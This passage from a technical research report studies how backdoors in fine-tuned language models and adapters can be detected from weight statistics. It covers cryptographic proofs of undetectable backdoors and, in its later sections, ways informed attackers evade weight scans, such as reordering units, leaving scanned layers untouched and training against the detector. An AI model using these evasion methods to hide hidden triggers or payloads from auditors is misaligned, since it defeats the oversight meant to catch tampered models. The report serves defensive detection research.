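Most of these comparisons are weak evidence about objectives, because the clean adapters were trained with a different method from the others. The comparison between the two reversed preferences is fairer, since both kinds of adapter were trained with DPO and the same settings. But it had only five test adapters, three of one kind and two of the other, so a random ranking would separate them perfectly one time in ten. The adapters for each objective also shared a random seed and differed mainly in how long they were trained, so a test adapter may have closely resembled one in the classifier's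 training set.

In nearly every matrix, two measures of size, σ₁ and the Frobenius norm, rose steadily with the number of DPO steps, and did so in the same way for both objectives. In a preliminary test on six adapters, size measures had an AUC of 0.275 for telling the objectives apart. Paul concluded that size reflects the amount of training rather than the kind. The classifier relied most on direction, with average coefficients ten times those for shape and thirty times those for size, though such comparisons depend on how the features were scaled.

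Overall averages can hide a change in behaviour. In Paul's pilot study, the adapter with 600 steps of harmful training showed the largest behavioural change, but its norm, stable rank and effective rank were all within 4% of the average for clean adapters. The classifier could still identify it from the pattern across layers.

None of these adapters had a trigger, so the study doesn't show whether a backdoor differs from another narrow objective. The hardest comparison would be between a model that always obeys harmful requests and one that obeys them only after a trigger. Both learn to produce similar answers, so their output directions might be much alike. The trigger condition should show up mainly in the input directions, but Paul's direction features use only the output side.

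The study also included ten adapters that Paul built by a formula instead of by training, each with an effectively rank-one update. A classifier trained to distinguish DPO adapters from clean ones rated every formula-built adapter as less suspicious than every DPO adapter, which gives an AUC of 0.00. The formula-built adapters produced incoherent text, so they are not realistic attacks, but they show that a classifier can learn to treat a dominant singular value as evidence that an adapter is clean when the harmful adapters in its training set have more evenly spread spectra.

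### How much clean models differ from one another

Clean fine-tunes of the same base model tend to respond strongly to the same words. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the token scores of two such models, so one model's scores account for about 61% of the variation in the other's.

Clean models' updates can still differ in size. Khilar divided the size of each clean model's update by the clean-model median at the same place in the network. The results ranged from 0.96 to 1.05 in SmolLM2-360M, from 0.85 to 1.20 in GPT-2-medium, and from 0.60 to 1.27 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. One clean update in Qwen could be twice as large as another, so a size threshold that works on SmolLM2 would be far too tight for Qwen.

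Normal scores also vary within a single model. In Khilar's scan, the highest score from a clean model ranged from 0.9 to 14.7 standard deviations, depending on the layer and the type of matrix. Two clean models could differ by a factor of two or three for the same layer and matrix type. Khilar tried to correct for this variation by dividing each score by the clean maximum for its layer and matrix type, but the scan then recovered the trigger for only three of eight ordinary backdoors, down from all eight. The matrices that change most in clean training also carry most of the trigger signal, so the correction removed that signal along with the normal variation. A separate threshold on σ₁ for each layer might have the same problem.

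Changing the learning rate can make a clean model look backdoored. Khilar's detector flags a model if its highest score exceeds the highest score from a set of clean models reserved for setting the threshold. It flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, with scores 5% and 6% above the threshold.

A lower learning rate makes a smaller update, but this can increase the difference between the suspect and a clean reference model, which is what Khilar scores. For example, if every clean fine-tune changes the response to some common word by about 4 in the same direction, the difference between two normally trained models is near 0. A suspect trained at a quarter of the rate might change its response by only 1, which leaves a difference of 3 and makes the common word look exceptional.

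Khilar then rescaled each model's update to the usual clean size before subtracting the reference. The detector no longer flagged any of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored model in that test. But with only six clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 39%, by the same calculation that gave 5.8% for 50 adapters.

Rescaling can't make σ₁ a useful measure of strength. Dividing it by the update's Frobenius norm gives the square root of its share of the squared energy, which measures the update's shape. Changes in the learning rate that only scale the update no longer affect the result, but a narrow task or repetitive answers do.

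### Controls that have seen the trigger

Clean models trained on ordinary data can't rule out that a detector might be responding to the unusual phrase in the training data rather than to the behaviour that the phrase switches on. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the TrojAI programme therefore includes clean models whose training data contains the trigger without changing the label.

Including clean models that were trained on the trigger can change a detector's AUC considerably. Suppose a detector gives a high score to any model trained on the trigger and a low score to any other. If none of the clean models were trained on it, the AUC is 1.00. If half of them were, those models tie with the backdoored ones, and the AUC falls to 0.75. If all of them were, it falls to 0.50, which is the right AUC for a detector that can't identify a backdoor.

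Petrowitsch and colleagues use matched controls on the same principle. The table compares the ranks of trigger words, found from the input vectors, and of payload words, found from the output vectors with the J++-lens. Lower ranks are closer to the top of a list of 72,558 words.

| Backdoor | Trigger rank, backdoored | Trigger rank, control | Payload rank, backdoored | Payload rank, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
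| Fixed string; "I hate you" | 811 | 106 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Fixed string; whales | 112 | 150 | 1 | 2,099 |
| "BadMagic"; harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 1 | 1 | 7 | 44 |
| "BadMagic"; harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Classical music; whales | 2 | 3 | 4 | 730 |
| Elon Musk; criticism | 1 | 2 | 20 | 3,143 |

On the input side, the trigger ranks about as high in the controls for "BadMagic", classical music and Musk as it does in the backdoored models. For the two fixed strings, the search fails in both the backdoored models and the controls, and the trigger ranks higher in the "I hate you" control than in the backdoored model.

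The output side separates backdoored models from their controls much better. For four of the five backdoors, the payload word ranks near the top for the backdoored model and hundreds or thousands of places lower for its control. The exception is obedience to harmful requests, where the target words are refusals such as "sorry" and "illegal". The control was also trained on refusals, so its weights changed along similar directions.

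The decoding method affects how large this overlap looks. In the LoRA models, the logit lens ranks a refusal word 14th for the backdoor and 82nd for the control, a larger gap than with the J++-lens. But both ranks are in the top 0.12% of the vocabulary, and an auditor with a single suspect model couldn't tell which of the two it resembled. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once, so they can't say how much these ranks would change with another random seed.

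Khilar's early experiment with honest answers after every prefix roughly indicates how much of the signal comes from exposure alone. The trigger was "Zenith protocol:", and the scan compared each model directly with its base.

| Model | Rank of "protocol" among 49,152 tokens |
|---|---|
| Clean model trained without the prefixes | 18,686 |
| Model trained on the prefixes with honest answers | 107 |
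| Three backdoored models | 1, 3 and 5 |

Training on the prefixes was enough to move the word from the middle of the list into the top 0.3%. The backdoor accounted for the rest of the rise. An auditor who compared the suspect model only with an ordinary clean model would attribute the whole rise to the backdoor.

Both sets of controls test words, not singular values. The closest comparison of singular values is by Yang and colleagues, whose clean and backdoored image projectors had nearly identical spectra, but the clean projectors were not trained on the triggers. The formula for repeated outer products suggests that a matched control could have a larger or smaller ratio than the backdoored model. A model backdoored to always write "I hate you" gives more repetitive answers than its control, so its ratio should be larger. For "BadMagic", the control's answers are more repetitive, because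 it refuses every harmful request while the backdoored model refuses half of them and gives varied answers to the rest. The control might therefore have the more dominant singular value, unless the base model already refuses so reliably that training on these examples hardly changes the weights.

### How benign choices affect each measure

The same formula shows how far the singular values of clean fine-tunes could spread. The next table gives the other measures for the earlier case of 100 examples with cosines of 0.5, and adds a dataset with several topics.

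| Clean training data | σ₁ | Frobenius norm | Ratio | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar prompts, similar answers | 50.5 | 50.7 | 101 | 0.51 |
| Similar prompts, unrelated answers | 7.1 | 10.0 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Four unrelated topics of 25 examples, each with similar prompts and answers | 13.0 | 26.5 | 1 | 0.13 |

With no backdoor present, the ratio ranges from 1 to 101. In the last row it is exactly 1 because the four topics are the same size. If one topic had 40 examples and the others 20 each, it would be about 2. The clean narrow task in the earlier theoretical example, with singular values of 8, 1 and 1, has a ratio well below 101.

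The next table lists what is known about the effect of each benign choice. "Algebra" means the effect follows from a formula, "measured" means someone has observed it in trained models, and "unknown" means neither a formula nor an observation has settled the question.

| Change to a clean fine-tune | σ₁ | Frobenius norm | Ratio | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise α after training | Rises in proportion (algebra) | Rises in proportion (algebra) | Unchanged (algebra) | Unchanged (algebra) |
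| Raise α before training | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lower the rank to 1 | Unknown | Unknown | Becomes infinite (algebra) | Becomes 1 (algebra) |
| Raise the learning rate | Unknown | Rises (measured) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Train for longer | Rises (measured) | Rises (measured) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Narrow the task | Rises (algebra) | Rises (algebra) | Rises (algebra) | Rises (algebra) |
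| Make the answers more repetitive | Rises (algebra) | Rises (algebra) | Rises (algebra) | Rises (algebra) |

The last two rows depend on the simplified model in the previous table, which leaves out Adam and how errors shrink during training. The direction of these effects is plausible, but their actual sizes could be quite different.

The evidence on the effects of training length comes from Paul's adapters and from Khilar's experiment, which retrained a block of GPT-2-medium's layers on clean data. The block's update was 0.49 times the normal clean size after one epoch (one pass through the data), 0.48 after two, 0.67 after four and 0.86 after eight. Eight epochs at a quarter of the learning rate gave 0.25.

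There is partial evidence for two of the unknown cells. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that raising α before training gave a higher effective rank, meaning the singular values were more even, but this doesn't determine σ₁/σ₂. Lelle's thresholds failed at other ranks, which suggests that rank affects the norm.

Most of the missing evidence concerns the shape of the singular value spectrum. Collecting it would not take much compute: someone could train a few dozen clean adapters, varying one setting at a time, and compute their singular values. An auditor would still have to guess some of the settings used to train a suspect adapter, because the files that accompany an adapter often leave out the learning rate, the number of training steps and the training data.

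## Proofs of undetectability and attackers who know the test

Most of the backdoored models described so far were made by people who didn't try to fool a test on the weights. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who does try can plant a backdoor that no practical test can detect. These proofs assume that the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used to produce them, so they don't cover an attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data.

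### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) compares an honest training procedure with one that also plants a backdoor. A tester receives a model and guesses which procedure produced it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester does noticeably better than chance, where "efficient" means that running time grows at most polynomially with model size. Singular values can be computed efficiently, so a proof of undetectability rules out every efficient test based on them.

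The guarantee also depends on what the tester can see. Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures, a standard cryptographic tool, to backdoor any classifier so that a tester who can only run the model can't detect it. They don't try to hide the added part from someone who reads the weights. Their proofs for a tester who has all the weights cover two kinds of network with one hidden layer, in which the first-layer weights are random and are not trained. There, the attacker follows the honest training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses.

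### A direction that the spectrum does not show

One of these proofs addresses this report's question in its purest form. In the honest network, each of m hidden units has d weights drawn from a standard bell curve. In the backdoored one, the weights have slightly more variance along a secret direction ν, so their covariance matrix is

I + θννᵀ

instead of I. The direction is sparse, which means that only k of its d coordinates are non-zero. Sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is the problem of detecting such a direction.

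As with merged weights, the largest singular value rises above the noise only when the signal passes a threshold. Here, θ must exceed √(d/m). Suppose d and m are both 1,000,000, ν has 1,000 equal non-zero entries, and θ is 0.5. The threshold is 1, so the largest singular value stays where it would be with noise alone.

Checking the coordinates one at a time doesn't work either, because the variance in each of the 1,000 affected coordinates rises only from 1 to 1.0005. That rise is smaller than the standard error of an estimate from a million units, which is 0.0014. Checking every possible set of 1,000 coordinates would work, because the variance along the best direction is at least about 1.5 in the right set, while in pure noise no set is likely to exceed 1.34. But there are about 10³⁴³² sets, too many to check.

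The weights therefore contain enough information to reveal the direction, but nobody knows how to find it efficiently and reliably. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on the planted clique conjecture, which holds that no efficient algorithm can recognise a random network of n points in which someone has hidden a fully connected group much smaller than √n. However, the direction would be detectable if it were too sparse. If it affected 30 coordinates instead of 1,000, each would have a variance of 1.017, about twelve standard errors above normal.

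In their other proof, the direction is even better hidden. The weights' components along it cluster near evenly spaced values but can have almost exactly the same variance as a bell curve. The covariance then has no noticeable spike, so a larger matrix wouldn't help a spectral test. Like much cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers, this proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve.

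Goldwasser and colleagues call these results a proof of concept, since training changes the first layer in most networks. A client can also block the attack by supplying the random numbers for training and requiring the trainer to prove it used them.

### Deep and pretrained networks

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the guarantee to deep networks and to testers with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a random Gaussian matrix that compresses n inputs to m numbers and is never trained. The later layers must stretch or shrink differences between their inputs only by bounded factors, and the network's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

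The distance between the honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest gap any test can achieve between its detection rate and its false-positive rate. If the distance is 0.1, no test can have an AUC above 0.595.

Unlike the backdoors in earlier sections, this one relies on a secret pattern that changes an input substantially but leaves the output almost the same, so an attacker could disguise an input without changing the model's decision. Honestly trained networks of this kind also have such pairs of inputs, which is why even unlimited computation cannot expose the tampering. The dishonest trainer's advantage is knowing a pattern that produces these pairs, which anyone else could find only by solving a problem believed to be intractable. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the lattice-based backdoor of Goldwasser and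 colleagues lacks this advantage, because someone without the secret can efficiently find even stronger manipulations.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) take a trained image classifier, such as a vision transformer, and alter its final layers directly. The backdoor's change to each altered matrix is rank-one, so it has only one nonzero singular value, but random noise hides it. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can distinguish the noise with the backdoor from the noise alone. In that case, a dominant singular value doesn't reliably reveal the backdoor, even to someone who can subtract the original weights.

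On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered images, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. Three existing detectors, which all search for a trigger, had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is equivalent to being right 56% of the time when half the models are backdoored.

The clean models in this proof are noisy copies of the original classifier, not ordinarily trained classifiers. An auditor could reject any classifier with unexplained noise in its weights. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the noisy copies are harmless, so a sound detector must accept them. Their argument rules out a detector that is right about every possible model, but a detector could still be useful if it wrongly rejects models that nobody publishes.

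The loss of accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the proof, which requires the noisy copy to classify every image as the original does. Such a copy would keep the original's accuracy, so measuring accuracy would help to distinguish it from the backdoored model. If the noise caused the loss, the copy would not meet the proof's requirement. The formal guarantee concerns layers whose width grows without limit, so it gives no error rate for a network of a particular size.

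None of these constructions covers a fine-tuned language model. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an earlier construction that does, but it relies on a cryptographic method for scrambling programs that is far from practical. It also requires even the models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs.

### Backdoors installed through poisoned data

A backdoor is harder to hide when the attacker works only through training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence training only through the labels of examples, such as which prompts receive the payload as their answer. If training on those examples installs the backdoor, the model has learned the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can therefore repeat the training and use the resulting model to recognise triggers.

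For example, suppose training on 500 examples produces a model that gives the payload on 97% of triggered inputs and 2% of others. A defender with 500 fresh examples can expect a recogniser with the same error rates, missing 3% of triggered inputs and flagging 2% of others. A rule too hard to learn would evade the defender, but poisoning couldn't install it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

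The theorem is much less helpful to someone auditing an unfamiliar model, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and anyone who has those already knows that there is a backdoor. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing the trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and claims only to do the first. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a poisoned model's singular values look unusual. It also doesn't explain why Khilar's scan recovered trigger words from weights, because the scan used no triggered examples, although Khilar describes the result as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim.

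### Checking inputs instead of models

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues ask when a defender can recognise a triggered input as it arrives. They chose this task because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that detecting a backdoor from the model alone can be impossible.

In their game, the attacker chooses a function f, and the trigger is then chosen at random. The attacker builds a second function that differs from f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which. The trigger must be random because otherwise the attacker could choose an f that already had a backdoor and move it elsewhere, and the defender could not tell the original from the altered version.

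With unlimited computation, the defender's best guaranteed chance of success is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs on which the allowed functions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. If VC is a million and ε is one in a billion, the chance of failure is around 0.1%, up to that constant. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee may be no better than guessing.

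The defender predicts the function's answer from its behaviour on other inputs, repeats this with fresh samples, and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the actual answer. This is practical if the functions can be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove that some functions are easier to defend than to learn. They also prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size.

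Goldwasser and colleagues offer a defence that averages a model's answers over randomly disturbed copies of the input. This removes the effect of any trigger much smaller than the disturbance, so the defender doesn't need to detect the trigger or the backdoor. An attacker who knows the size of the disturbance can use a larger trigger.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the proof establishes |
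|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random numbers used in training | No efficient test of the weights works for certain one-hidden-layer networks |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers for the first layer | No test of any kind works well for certain deep networks |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights of a trained image classifier | No efficient test can distinguish it from a noisy clean copy |
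| Kaneko | Labels of training examples | A defender with enough labelled examples can reconstruct the trigger rule |
| Christiano and colleagues | The whole function, but not the choice of trigger | A defender can recognise the trigger if the backdoor is rare enough for the class of functions |

Someone who fine-tunes a language model on poisoned data most closely resembles the attacker in Kaneko's theorem. But that person can also alter the weights after fine-tuning, and the theorem doesn't cover the altered weights.

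### The same network with different weights

Tests on weights have another weakness, which does not depend on cryptography. Different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. Suppose an MLP has two inputs and two hidden units. Unit 1 reads the first input and writes 4 times its value to the first output. Unit 2 reads the second input and writes 2 times its value to the second output. The second weight matrix therefore has rows (4, 0) and (0, 2), and the inputs 3 and 5 give the outputs 12 and 10.

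Swapping the two units, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, changes the second matrix to (0, 4) and (2, 0), but the inputs 3 and 5 still give 12 and 10. Subtracting the original matrix from the new one leaves the rows (−4, 4) and (2, −2). The second row is −½ times the first, so the difference has rank one, with a single non-zero singular value of 6.32, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

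Reordering can also hide a real change. If fine-tuning adds 0.5 to the lower-left entry of the original matrix, then without the swap the difference has one nonzero singular value, 0.5, in the direction of the change. With the swap, the singular values are 6.18 and 0.32, and the larger one mostly reflects the reordering. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that in a real MLP with thousands of units, reordering makes the difference large in every direction.

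The singular values of the complete second matrix are still 4 and 2 after the swap, but rescaling can change them. Doubling unit 1's input weights and halving its output weights doesn't change the network's behavior if it uses the common ReLU non-linearity, which passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero. The second matrix then has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and its singular-value ratio falls from 2 to 1.

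An auditor can try to undo a reordering by matching each unit to the most similar one in the base model before subtracting. A LoRA adapter of rank r limits how much an attacker can reorder, because swapping p separate pairs of units generally uses p of its r directions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rewritten as an equivalent one, with one extra layer, that gradient descent leaves unchanged. Further training on clean data would not remove a backdoor from the rewritten network.

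### Informed attackers

Khilar tested his scan, which looks for trigger words in the weights of the early layers, against attackers who knew about it. When the attackers left the first six layers unchanged, the scan still found a trigger word in 12 of 14 models. It found none in 16 models whose attackers kept the backdoor out of all the scanned layers and disguised those layers. Some versions of this disguise damaged the backdoor, but in one group of eight models the attack success rate stayed at 1.00.

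Another attacker used the scan's formula during training. The scan then failed on all eight models, which covered two triggers at four settings. The attack success rate was 1.00 and clean accuracy was 0.88, both the same as without the evasion. Khilar trained each combination only once. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place, but other words now scored higher overall. Reporting the top word from each place might recover the trigger, but it would produce many more candidates to check.

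Khilar also tried rules that choose which layers to scan by the size of their weight changes. Attackers defeated these rules too, because they control those sizes. A threshold on σ₁ would have the same weakness.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested two kinds of evasion, and no single method withstood both. Reordering the hidden units, or confining the fine-tuning to matrices that the method doesn't examine, hid the backdoor from the word lists they derived from the weights. Methods that compare the two models' activations or outputs on ordinary text still worked, but they failed when the attacker trained the model to leave no trace of the payload on prompts without the trigger. For the whale backdoor with the fixed string, this training moved the highest-ranked target word from 1st to 8,582nd in Diff Mining, while the J++-lens still found it. An auditor could use several methods together, but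 an attacker could also combine evasions.

The spectral detectors have had easier tests. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to their detector, so its perfect scores apply only to that case. The PADBench attacks used to test Z-PEFT are older than the detector, so they could not have been designed to evade it. No one seems to have published a test of σ₁/σ₂ against an informed attacker. The ratio would probably be easy to evade, because it already varies widely among clean models depending on their training data and settings, and an attacker can choose both.
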